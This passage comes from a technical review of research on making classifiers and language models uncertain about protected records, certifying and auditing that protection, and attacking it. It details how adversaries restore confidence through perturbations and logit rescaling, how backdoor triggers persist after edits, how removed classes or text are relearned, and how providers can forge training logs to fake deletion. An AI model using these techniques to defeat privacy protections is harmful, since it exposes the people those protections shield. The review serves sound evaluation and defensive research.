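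| Dataset and network | Confidence distance, random labels | Confidence distance, Algorithm 1 | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.010 | 0.070 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| KMNIST, ResNet18 | 0.019 | 0.257 | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 0.013 | 0.280 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.818 | 0.270 | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.189 | 0.298 | 17.6% | 65.5% |

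On the first three datasets, random labels produced more uncertainty than Algorithm 1, with accuracy at least as high. On CIFAR-10 they hardly reduced the model's confidence, even with 5,000 copies of each image, and on CIFAR-100 they ruined its accuracy. Algorithm 1 is therefore more dependable on complex images, and it avoids retraining from scratch, but a provider with a simple task might prefer random labels. The published ViT-B results on CIFAR-100 can't be used to compare the two methods because the random-label figures are identical to those for the ResNet50.

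The other approach, GaussianUniform, gives every clean training image a random label and also trains on noisy copies of the whole dataset. It aims to make the model uncertain about clean images but accurate on noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 73.3% on noisy test images, well below Algorithm 1's 90.0% on clean ones. Its confidence distance on the protected images was still 0.573. Large networks can memorise random labels, which would explain the model's confidence in them.

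### Similar methods with other aims

Ashiq and colleagues took their uncertainty loss from Pereyra and colleagues (2017), who penalised highly confident predictions in general during training to discourage the model from fitting its training data too closely (regularisation). Algorithm 1 applies the penalty to a short list of records and is meant to keep the model confident about everything else.

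Some unlearning methods also make a model less confident about chosen records, but leave its predictions far from an even split. Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) designed *LoTUS* to make the altered model resemble one retrained without those records. They reason that training on a record makes a model overconfident about it, so they remove only the excess confidence. To estimate the right level without retraining, they measure the original model's accuracy on images it has never seen, and aim for the same accuracy on the records it should forget.

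LoTUS trains a copy of the model to imitate the original's probabilities after softening them with a temperature, which it recalculates in each epoch:

temperature = exp(α × (copy's accuracy on records to forget − original's accuracy on unseen images))

Spartalis and colleagues set α to 2. If the two accuracies are 100% and 90%, the temperature is 1.22, and dividing the birthmark's logits by it would lower "Melanoma" from 0.844 to 0.781. If the copy's accuracy then falls to 85%, the temperature drops to 0.90, which makes the probabilities sharper again. The method also adds random noise to the targets, so the copy sometimes learns a different answer.

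This works well for unlearning. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, LoTUS differed from a retrained model by an average of 3.5 percentage points across four accuracy measures, compared with 7.5 for the best rival method. But it probably wouldn't help the person with the birthmark any more than retraining does.

*AdaProb* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same target as Algorithm 1, which gives every class equal probability on the records that the model should forget. It then moves these targets closer to the model's original outputs, while keeping the total probability of each class across the dataset fixed, and trains the weights to match the adjusted targets. An earlier version (2024) explains that the method adjusts the targets because perfectly even outputs are an artificial pattern, so an attacker could easily detect which records the provider had removed.

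In a test on photos of faces, the AdaProb model misclassified only 0.05% of the images it was supposed to forget, compared with 0.33% for a retrained model. This is a success by the standards of unlearning, but under the threat that Ashiq and colleagues describe, it would be a failure if the model was also confident, because an adversary could still get the original answer for almost every face. Ashiq and colleagues accept that someone may discover which records are on the protected list, so they have no reason to make the outputs look natural.

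### Language models and multiple-choice questions

Algorithm 1 needs a fixed list of classes, but a language model can answer a question about someone in countless ways. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions about a chosen person. Their method, DF-MCQ, trains a model to give every answer letter equal probability.

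The language model first writes 20 passages about the person, then turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to mark the correct answers, because the goal is an even split of probability whichever answer is right. Training adds two losses with equal weight. The first is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the answer letters and an even split, as in Algorithm 1. The second keeps the model's answers about 100 celebrities close to those of the original model, so that it does not become uncertain about everyone.

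Sun and colleagues tested this on ten people with Wikipedia pages, two at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. With five options the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61. The "related facts" in the table, such as where a town is, come from the same Wikipedia pages but are not about the person.

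| Measure | Original model | After DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Refused open-ended questions about the person | 0% | 92.7% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy about the person | 74.3% | 18.9% |
| Entropy of those answers (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy on related facts | 76.7% | 63.2% |

The model did no better than guessing among five options. It also learned to say that it had no information about the person, although the training questions contained no refusals. Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until this happened, so the refusals were partly a result of tuning. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 88.2% of the time. The loss of 13.5 points on related facts is substantial, although Sun and colleagues call the damage to other knowledge slight.

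The paper contrasts DF-MCQ with WHP+, which trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name in place of theirs. The WHP+ model answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question about the target, whether or not that was correct. If someone used WHP+ to suppress a false criminal accusation, the model might confirm the accusation.

DF-MCQ did not remove every trace of the knowledge either. When Sun and colleagues forced the model to answer yes or no, it was nearly undecided on each question, with an entropy of 0.65 out of a maximum of 0.69, but it answered "yes" to 78% of true statements about the person and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. They attribute some of the remaining pattern to general clues, such as a name that suggests a nationality. They also conclude that the method truly removes knowledge, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested only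 the model's answers, and a model can hold information in its weights without revealing it in response to those questions.

The approach suits cases like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's, where a model given only a name produces a false story. It may not help a loan applicant with an outdated credit file. A lender would paste the file into the prompt and ask whether the applicant is likely to default, so the model would not need to know anything about the person beforehand. DF-MCQ flattens answers that depend on what the model learned in training, and Sun and colleagues did not test it on questions that include the record.

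## What a certificate of uncertainty proves

The person with the birthmark cannot watch a provider retrain its model, and the provider has reasons to skip the work. Algorithm 1 takes computing time, and it lowered the ResNet50s' test accuracy by up to 12.8 points. A provider could claim to have protected the photo and then release the old weights under a new version number, so the person or a regulator may want proof.

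Ashiq and colleagues designed Algorithm 2 to produce a certificate that a third party could inspect. The certificate is a mathematical guarantee about the weights, but for the model they tested, the guarantee is too weak to rule anything out. Anyone who wants to know whether an open-weight model is uncertain about a record will learn more by running the model on that record.

### One step and some noise

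Algorithm 2 uses the same combined loss as Algorithm 1, plus a penalty on large weights. The weights that minimise this total are the ideal model. Algorithm 1 approaches its minimum in many small steps, whereas Algorithm 2 takes one large step and then adds noise:

1. At the trained weights w, compute the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the Hessian H, a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes.
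2. Take a Newton step to the new weights w − (H + λI)⁻¹g. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and adding it to the diagonal of H can make an otherwise impossible inversion possible.
3. Calculate Δ, an upper limit on the distance between the new weights and the ideal ones.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Suppose a model has one weight, and the slope of its loss is 6 and rises by 2 for each unit increase in the weight. The slope would be zero 3 units lower, so the Newton step reduces the weight by 3. This lands exactly on the minimum if the slope changes at a constant rate. In a real model the rate varies, so the step misses by at most Δ. The noise hides this error, because two sets of weights at most Δ apart are hard to distinguish once both have this much noise.

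### Closeness to the ideal model

The numbers ε and δ have the same role as in differential privacy. For every set T of possible models, the certificate requires

Pr[released model ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ideal model ∈ T] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. In words, the released weights must be statistically hard to distinguish from those of the ideal model.

Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and let T be the set of models that confidently classify the birthmark as melanoma. If the ideal model is in T 1% of the time, the released model can be in T at most 2.7% of the time. But if the ideal model is always in T, the released model must be in T at least 99.999% of the time. The certificate protects the person only if the ideal model is uncertain about their photo. The ideal model balances uncertainty against accuracy, and the bound on its uncertainty for θ = 0.75 was too weak to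 rule out a confident answer.

The guarantee also covers the distribution of weights that the algorithm could produce, but the insurer downloads only one set. Even with a strong certificate, an occasional release could be confident about the birthmark.

The proof also has a gap. If the loss has a single minimum, the ideal model is one exact set of weights, and a model with Gaussian noise has zero probability of matching it. The inequality then fails when T contains only the ideal weights. Ashiq and colleagues instead prove that the released model is close to a copy of the ideal model with the same noise added. That is a reasonable standard when the noise is small, but with enough noise, both models would be useless and still meet it.

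### How large ε becomes

In the experiment, Ashiq and colleagues set the noise σ to 0.001 directly instead of choosing ε and calculating σ from it. They acknowledge that this makes ε and δ large, which they describe as typical of differential privacy and certified unlearning. They do not report ε, but their other settings are enough to calculate it.

They limited the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to C = 10 and set λ to 0.0001. They also set M, which limits how fast the Hessian can change, to 1, and took the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, λ_min, to be 0. Their formula then gives

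Δ = 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min) = 20 × 10.0001/0.0001 ≈ 2,000,000

Any two permitted sets of weights are vectors of length 10 or less, so they can be at most 20 apart. This limit is 100,000 times that distance. A provider could prove a better limit by skipping the Newton step and adding noise to the original weights. Changing λ would not help, because the formula never gives less than 2C when λ_min is zero.

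The table compares the two options for δ = 0.00001.

| Method | Δ | σ needed for ε = 1 | ε when σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step, with the published formula | 2,000,020 | 9.7 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| No Newton step | 20 | 97 | 2 × 10⁸ |

The last column follows the approach of Balle and Wang (2018), who calibrated the noise from the Gaussian distribution itself in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. Rearranging the noise formula would give smaller values, 9.7 billion and 97,000, but the formula is valid only for ε below 1, and Balle and Wang showed that it cannot be extended to large ε.

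For comparison, the label-privacy experiments described earlier used values of ε between 2 and 8. When ε is 200 million, e^ε is so large that the released model can satisfy the inequality and still be confident about the birthmark every time, even if the ideal model almost never is.

More noise would not make the certificate useful. Noise with σ = 97 would make the model unusable, because across the 7,850 weights it would have a length of about 8,600, while the weight vector has a length of at most 10. At σ = 0.001 the noise has a length of about 0.09, which leaves the model usable but is too small to give a meaningful guarantee.

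The true distance to the ideal model may be far smaller than Δ, since Δ covers the worst case. For a model this small, the provider could find the minimum numerically and measure the distance. That distance would have to be about 0.0002 or less to justify ε = 1 at σ = 0.001. But a provider that had found the minimum could release the ideal model instead.

Some of the inputs are also assumptions. Ashiq and colleagues choose M as a setting, although the guarantee requires its true value. They set λ_min to zero because they consider the loss convex, meaning it never curves downwards. But for this experiment they replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the model's probabilities and an even split. With two classes, that loss curves downwards once the model is more than about 79% confident, and confident predictions are the ones that need protection. The loss on retained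 records may curve upwards enough to compensate, but the provider would have to check.

### Results on handwritten digits

Ashiq and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on logistic regression with MNIST digits, using 100 protected records and θ = 0.75.

| Method | Accuracy, retained records | Test accuracy | Confidence distance, protected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.1% | 91.8% | 0.807 |
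| Retraining without the protected records | 92.0% | 92.1% | 0.807 |
| Random labels | 86.4% | 86.0% | 0.313 |
| Label differential privacy | 57.1% | 57.4% | 0.125 |
| Algorithm 1 | 87.8% | 87.7% | 0.180 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.1% | 87.2% | 0.280 |

Algorithm 2 lowered average confidence on the protected records from 91% to 38%, but it also lowered accuracy by about five points. Algorithm 1, which provides no certificate, did slightly better on all three measures. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 50 epochs before taking the Newton step, so the step may have contributed little. The experiment is better evidence that training can make a small model uncertain than that the certified part of the method works.

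The recommended θ was not the best choice here either. In single runs of Algorithm 2, a θ of 0.85 gave higher test accuracy than 0.75 (88.4%) and a lower confidence distance (0.206). At 0.95, the distance fell to 0.092 and accuracy to 85.7%.

With 500 protected records instead of 100, accuracy fell to 5.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. This may be because more protected records produce a larger gradient, and a Newton step can overshoot badly in directions where the loss is almost flat. A widely used model could easily receive 500 requests for protection.

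Those requests would also arrive over time. Ashiq and colleagues give an online version that takes a new step for each batch of requests and adds noise at the end. As printed, its formula divides σ by the number of batches, although their theorem requires the full σ. After ten batches, the noise would be ten times too small for the stated ε.

### Larger networks

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For the smaller vision transformer, with about 20 million weights, that is about 400 trillion entries. The time needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of weights.

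Algorithm 3 avoids this by estimating the Newton step from a sample of records. It repeatedly picks a protected record with probability θ or a retained one with probability 1 − θ, and uses the curvature of the loss on that record to refine the estimate. It can then average several estimates. It never stores the whole Hessian, and it also works for a model whose training stopped early.

The estimate weakens the certificate, because the limit on the error now holds only with a chosen probability and includes extra terms. With C = 10 and the smoothness constants set to 1, one of these terms adds at least 1.25 to Δ however many estimates the provider averages. For a non-convex network, λ must also exceed the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Such a strong penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and Ashiq and colleagues note that large values of λ take the model off the Pareto frontier.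 The certificate would then show that the provider's model is close to one that no longer strikes the best balance between uncertainty and accuracy.

The tables for the certified method cover only logistic regression on MNIST. The larger networks that gave the best results with Algorithm 1 have no certificate.

### Checking the provider's work

Even with a small ε, an auditor would need evidence that the provider had run the algorithm. One set of weights cannot provide it, because Gaussian noise could in principle produce any weights. The auditor also doesn't have the ideal model for comparison. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) raises the same problem for unlearning, where the missing reference is the retrained model. It calls definitions that rely on this reference "generally not auditable" and proposes a test of statistical independence that does not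 need it.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why weights are poor evidence of how a provider trained a model. Suppose a provider logs the batch of records used at each training step and the resulting weights. An auditor can recompute each step and check that the weights match, within a small tolerance for rounding. But different batches can produce almost the same change in the weights. A dishonest provider can therefore replace every batch in the log that contained the birthmark photo with a similar batch that did not. The log then appears to show training without the photo, although the model has not changed.

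Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a provider can make is about which algorithm it ran. They apply this to certified unlearning, since its guarantee holds only if the provider used the certified algorithm. Algorithm 2's guarantee also holds only if the provider ran Algorithm 2.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two ways for a provider to cheat when asked to delete records. In the first, the provider retrains the model but replaces each deleted record with the most similar retained record of the same class. The training log is genuine, so the method passes even an exact recomputation. It also passes a backdoor test, in which people plant mislabelled images with a hidden pattern, ask the provider to delete them, and check whether the pattern still triggers the wrong label.

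The second way, which is much faster, is to forge a new log from the original training run. After the supposed deletion of 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, the model still had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 100% on those images, compared with 83.6% after honest retraining. But the forged log passes recomputation only if the auditor tolerates small errors, about 0.001 per step in these tests, and this method failed the backdoor test.

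The forged log is the more worrying result, because the provider saves money and keeps what the model learned from the deleted data. The first method takes slightly longer than honest retraining, and on CIFAR-10 its models scored between 82.4% and 83.8% on the deleted images, so they had kept little that honest retraining would remove. An auditor who required exact recomputation would stop the forged-log method.

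Algorithm 2 would be easier to audit in this way, because its Newton step uses all the data at once and leaves no batches to choose. An auditor with the original weights, the training data and the protected records could repeat the step. A provider could still exploit the noise by drawing it many times and keeping the version it liked best, unless someone else supplied the random numbers. The provider would also have to give a third party the training data and a list of people with bad records.

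### Running the model on the record

The person can do a much simpler check by downloading the released model, running it on the birthmark photo and reading the probabilities. This requires no log, training data or trust in the provider. If the model gives "Melanoma" a probability of 0.844, the protection has failed, whatever the certificate guarantees. If all three classes get about 0.333, an insurer that runs the same file on the same photo will get those probabilities too.

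*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, divides them into behavioural and parametric methods. Running the model is a behavioural check. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that the model has lost what it learned. For any model that passes an output test, they can build another with identical outputs whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the model before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero.

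The objection is weaker for test-time privacy than for unlearning. Unlearning is a claim about the influence of past data, which outputs reveal only indirectly. The insurer wants a confident prediction, and the output test measures confidence directly. But an insurer with the weights can also alter the model, and might recover a confident prediction if the model still holds a hidden copy of the original features.

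Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a good output can be misleading. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor and then edited one layer to remove it, knowing only 10% of the poisoned images. The edit reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But the earlier layers still stored the trigger, and the attack returned after one to ten training steps.

One recommended test compares each hidden layer with the same layer in several models retrained without the data. This suits unlearning, but a retrained model is the wrong reference for induced uncertainty. An auditor could instead attack the released model as an insurer might, for example by rescaling its logits, altering the photo slightly or training the model a little further. If the model passed, the auditor would have shown only that those attacks failed.

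Exact proof of deletion is possible for some simple models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built classifiers from hand-designed image filters and formulas that depend on the data only through sums, so a provider can delete a record by subtracting its contribution to those sums. The result matched retraining in all 2,400 requests they tested, but the version that used only hand-designed filters was 49% accurate on CIFAR-10. The proof does not cover uncertainty.

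Comparing the models before and after deletion also revealed which records had been removed. This attack scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An audit that published both versions of a model could expose people in the same way.

Running the model works as an audit only when the auditor has the weights the insurer uses. A company that keeps its model private could show an auditor a different one. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs can prevent this, because they can prove a fact about a model without revealing its weights.

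### Why the provider cannot certify deletion as well

Certified unlearning requires the same closeness to a retrained model. Ashiq and colleagues advise a provider to choose between it and this certificate, because the two conflict when applied to the same record.

Suppose a retrained model would be confident about the birthmark 99% of the time, and the ideal model from Algorithm 2 only 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearning certificate allows at most a 2.7% chance that the released model is *not* confident, and the uncertainty certificate allows at most a 2.7% chance that it *is*. These two probabilities must add up to 100%, so no model can meet both limits.

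If someone asks a provider to erase their photo and also to stop the model from making confident predictions about it, the two requests are hard to meet together. The provider has to use the photo to train the model to be uncertain about it, so the new weights depend on the data that the person wanted removed.

The conflict depends on ε and on how far apart the two reference models are. If the retrained model would be uncertain about the photo anyway, the certificates may be compatible. In the example, the two limits stop contradicting each other once ε reaches about 3.9. At the values implied by the MNIST experiment, the limits exclude almost nothing. If the retrained weights also have a length of at most 10, a provider could qualify for both certificates at an ε of about 200 million just by adding noise of 0.001 to the original model.

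## Attacks on induced uncertainty, and attempts to harden it

An insurer that holds the weights of a protected skin classifier can try to get a confident answer about the birthmark by altering the photo slightly, rescaling the logits, examining the network's inner layers or training the model further. Ashiq and colleagues found that altering photos restored much of the confidence that Algorithm 1 had removed from some models. Evidence about the other attacks comes mostly from research on unlearning.

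### Searching for a confident answer near the record

The simplest of the three attacks adds a small random amount to each pixel. A stronger one, adapted from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel should raise the model's output, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. The strongest, adapted from projected gradient descent (PGD), takes 40 such steps and keeps each pixel's total change within a fixed limit. A limit of 8/255 means that no pixel changes by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see.

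The table shows the average confidence distance on protected images after Algorithm 1, under the largest attack that Ashiq and colleagues tried on each dataset. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network without a ResNet's image-processing layers.

| Dataset and network | Attack size | No attack | Noise | One step | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 8/255 | 0.037 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.632 |
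| MNIST, ResNet18 | 8/255 | 0.070 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.638 |
| KMNIST, ResNet18 | 8/255 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 0.520 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 2/255 | 0.289 | 0.519 | 0.613 | 0.640 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 2/255 | 0.377 | 0.301 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 2/255 | 0.270 | 0.336 | 0.407 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 2/255 | 0.298 | 0.276 | 0.421 | 0.468 |

Forty steps of the attack raised the MLP's average confidence from 14% to 73%. The attack was much weaker when alterations were limited to 2/255, raising the distance only to 0.185. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet50's average confidence rose from 37% to 53%. Ashiq and colleagues conclude that their method defends effectively in most of these tests, and it left the models less confident than unprotected ones. But the CIFAR tests stopped at a quarter of the limit used on MNIST, so they don't show how those models would perform against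 an equally large attack.

The gradient attacks were also weaker than they could have been. They maximise the log-sum-exp of the logits, a smooth approximation of the largest logit, which can rise without any increase in confidence. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, adding 1 to every logit raises the log-sum-exp from 4.17 to 5.17 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When the probabilities are nearly equal, as they should be on a protected record, following the gradient raises the average logit but does little to separate one class from the rest. An insurer could instead maximise the probability of "Melanoma" directly. The results are therefore better read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

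On SVHN, noise raised the confidence distance from 0.289 to 0.519, but oddly, half as much noise gave exactly the same figure. On CIFAR-10, noise made the ResNet18 less confident, and the amount again made little difference. Something else in the attack code, such as the way it loads or rescales images, may have caused part of the change. If so, the result would still be a concern, because insurers also resize and re-save photos.

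The PGD attack requires an insurer acting in bad faith, one that searches for a confident answer with 40 gradient steps. The same technique can push an unprotected classifier towards a chosen answer, so the result is no more evidence about the person than an invented number would be. An indifferent insurer would not go to this trouble, but it could alter a photo by accident. The noise results may therefore matter more than the larger PGD figures for the person with the birthmark.

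Individual records can have a similar problem after unlearning. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) looked for deleted images that an unlearned model could still recognise when they were slightly altered, but a model retrained without them could not. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted images showed this "residual knowledge" at a perturbation of about 0.03.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, some disagreement between the two models is inevitable near a record. However, the probability that the theorem guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), or about 0.003% when ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001. The measured 7% is much stronger evidence of a practical problem.

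### Confident but wrong

Ashiq and colleagues reply that when an attack restores confidence, the model's answer is usually wrong, so the adversary is at best "confidently wrong". They support this with the model's accuracy on protected records. The original models had classified between 96% and 100% of these images correctly, so a correct answer in these tests nearly always matches the original prediction.

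| Dataset and network | Correct after Algorithm 1 | Correct after 40 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 71% | 41% |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 28% | 54% |
| KMNIST, ResNet18 | 50% | 55% |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 40% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 60% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 55% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 48% | 11% |

The reply fits the results for CIFAR and the MLP. On the other three models, the attack raised both confidence and accuracy, leaving more than half of the answers correct. Some of the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the attack rather than the defence, because a single gradient step cut the unprotected ResNet50's accuracy on the same images from 100% to 56%.

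A confident wrong answer can also cause the harm that the defence is meant to prevent, as "Melanoma" does in the skin-photo example. Ashiq and colleagues say that an adversary may not care about the true label and needs only a confident prediction to act on.

The reply is stronger under their formal game, where the adversary wants one particular harmful prediction. If that prediction is the original model's answer, the attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 recovered it for only 32% of the images. But the provider cannot know which answer would be harmful, so a defence that sometimes gives a confident random answer protects people less than one that never gives a confident answer.

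Ashiq and colleagues report accuracy and average confidence separately, so the share of people for whom the original answer returns with high confidence is unknown. A model that is 32% accurate with an average confidence of 53% might be almost certain about the images it gets right, or about the ones it gets wrong.

### What the ranking of classes gives away

An adversary may not need to attack the model, because the order of the probabilities still reveals much of the original answer even when they look uncertain. After Algorithm 1, the ResNet50's top class was still correct for 55% of the protected CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for random guessing. On CIFAR-100 it was correct for 48%, compared with 1% for guessing.

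Low confidence can be misleading. The MLP's average confidence on protected images was only 14%, yet its top class was correct 71% of the time. An insurer that knew this would have good reason to trust the top class and ignore its probability. The insurer could find this out by running Algorithm 1 on its own model and checking how often the top class stays the same.

A program that records only the top class would also discard the uncertainty. If the skin classifier gave "Melanoma" 0.34 and the other two classes 0.33 each, the program would still write "Melanoma" in the person's file.

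Training leaves this trace because the uncertainty loss becomes very small before the order disappears. If the MLP gives its top class a probability of 0.137 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the KL divergence from an even split is 0.007, compared with a maximum of 2.303. Training then has little loss left to reduce, even though one class still stands out.

Confidence distance alone doesn't show whether a model still favours the correct class. On MNIST, the MLP had a lower distance than the ResNet18 (0.037 against 0.070) but gave the correct class far more often. A provider should therefore also check how often the top class matches the original prediction, and aim for the rate expected from guessing.

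An adversary can turn the top class's small lead into a large one by rescaling the logits, as with the earlier model whose last layer the provider had divided by 100. Suppose the top of ten classes has a probability of 0.37, the average for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, and the other nine have 0.07 each. The top class is then 5.29 times as probable as any other. Multiplying every logit by 4 raises this ratio to the fourth power, or about 781. The new top probability is 781/(781 + 9), or about 0.99.

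This is a calculation, not a published attack, and individual records will differ from the average. If the second class had a probability of 0.30, dividing the logits by 0.25 would raise the top class to only 0.70, while dividing by 0.05 would raise it to 0.985. Scaling the logits also works on much flatter outputs. If the MLP's top class has a probability of 0.137 and the other classes are equal, multiplying the logits by 19 raises the top class to 0.99.

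Rescaling the logits adds no information, because it leaves the classes in the same order. Even if it raised the CIFAR-10 model's apparent confidence to 99%, the top class would still be correct for only 55% of the protected images. The larger number would not help an insurer assess risk accurately, but it would help one that needed an impressive figure to justify a refusal. Rescaling cannot put one class ahead of the others if the logits are exactly equal, although training rarely makes them so.

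### Traces inside the network

An image classifier's last hidden layer turns the image into a list of numbers called features, from which the final layer computes a score, or logit, for each class. Someone with the weights can read the features, which may reveal a class that the output no longer shows. The research described next examined models that had unlearned a whole class, such as every photo of a cat, so its results apply only indirectly to a single protected photo.

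*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared the features of unlearned CIFAR-10 models with those of ten models retrained without the removed class. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same images, with 1 for a perfect match. On the removed class, another retrained model scored 0.800. Models unlearned with SCRUB and SSD scored 0.517 and 0.603, although neither classified any image of that class correctly. These methods therefore do not reproduce all the changes that retraining makes to a network.

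A network can differ from a retrained one because it kept too much old knowledge or because the unlearning method scrambled the network, so a mismatch alone does not show that the old knowledge is still there. A method called Amnesiac scored only 0.087, further from retraining than SCRUB or SSD, but was the hardest of the methods to reverse in a later relearning test.

Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, looked for a more specific trace by clustering the features of a ResNet-18 that had unlearned one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Clustering algorithms group similar items without using labels. If the images form ten groups as neatly as nine, the unlearned class may still be distinct inside the network. By this test, the class was still recoverable after three of the five unlearning methods they compared.

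The margins were very small. On the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.001 higher with ten groups than with nine and failed, while Le and colleagues' own method scored 0.002 lower and passed. The scores measure how neatly the images form groups, not how many an adversary could label correctly, so the verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe" are stronger than the evidence supports.

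The weights can also reveal which class a provider removed. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, designed attacks that need only the unlearned model, not the earlier version. An attacker with a few training images retrains the final layer on small sets of retained and unrelated data and compares the resulting weights with the released ones. Without any training images, the attacker generates a typical image for each class and looks for the class with unusual predictions, using criteria that include their entropy. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks against five unlearning methods on four image datasets and report high success rates.

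Induced uncertainty makes this kind of detection easier, because a nearly even output on an ordinary-looking photo suggests that the record is protected. Detecting protection is not a violation under the threat model, but an adversary could use it to identify records worth attacking.

An insurer with a single protected photo could also average the features of ordinary melanoma photos, do the same for each harmless condition, and see which average is closest to the features of the birthmark photo. This would require no other protected records. Algorithm 1 changes every layer, so the last hidden layer may no longer place the photo near its original class, but an earlier layer might. Ashiq and colleagues' attack tests measured only outputs, so they don't show whether this attack would work.

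### Relearning a removed class

Relearning usually means training the altered model further. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) describes a way to recover a removed class without further training. Its Prototypical Relearning Attack averages the features of five images from the class and puts that average into the final layer as the class's weights. The final layer scores an image by how well its features match these weights, so images from the removed class will score highly again if their features are still similar to one another.

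The attack mixes the new weights with the old ones so that accuracy on the other classes falls by at most one percentage point. The table shows selected results for a ResNet-18 that had unlearned one CIFAR-10 class.

| Method | Accuracy on the removed class | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0.0% | 58.7% |
| Random labels | 0.8% | 64.1% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 83.8% |
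| SalUn | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Boundary Expand | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| NegGrad | 0.2% | 2.5% |

The retrained model was trained without the removed class, yet it reached 58.7% with just five images, evidently because features learned from cats and horses can help it recognise dogs. Recovery therefore suggests that an unlearned model kept specific knowledge only if the model scores clearly above this benchmark. SalUn and Boundary Expand do, but random labelling, the method here most like induced uncertainty, scored only about five points above retraining.

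In Ha and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning on a few images for one epoch recovered much less than the new attack, so a provider that tried only fine-tuning could have concluded that its model was safe. NegGrad resisted the new attack, but it had already cut accuracy on retained images to 88%.

Yong and colleagues did find that longer fine-tuning worked. They trained models on five images of the removed class until the models correctly classified at least 90% of test images from that class.

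| Method | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

SSD and POUR-D recovered faster than the retrained models and remained more useful afterwards, which suggests that they had kept something specific to the removed class. SCRUB's fast recovery is weaker evidence of this, because its model got every other class wrong and may have been giving the same answer to every image.

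### Relearning in language models

Language models can recover removed text even when the new training data does not contain it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distance Is Not Enough* using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The removed material covers a set of these invented authors, so the test is closer to unlearning a group of records than a class or a single record.

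Researchers measured how much of the removed text a model could still reproduce. A small Llama model scored 0.105 after the text was removed with a method called RMU. Fine-tuning on retained data alone raised this to 0.412, and adding some of the removed data raised it to 0.742. The corresponding scores for a model trained without the removed text were 0.064, 0.063 and 0.071. The retained data could not have supplied the missing text, so RMU must have hidden knowledge that was still in the weights.

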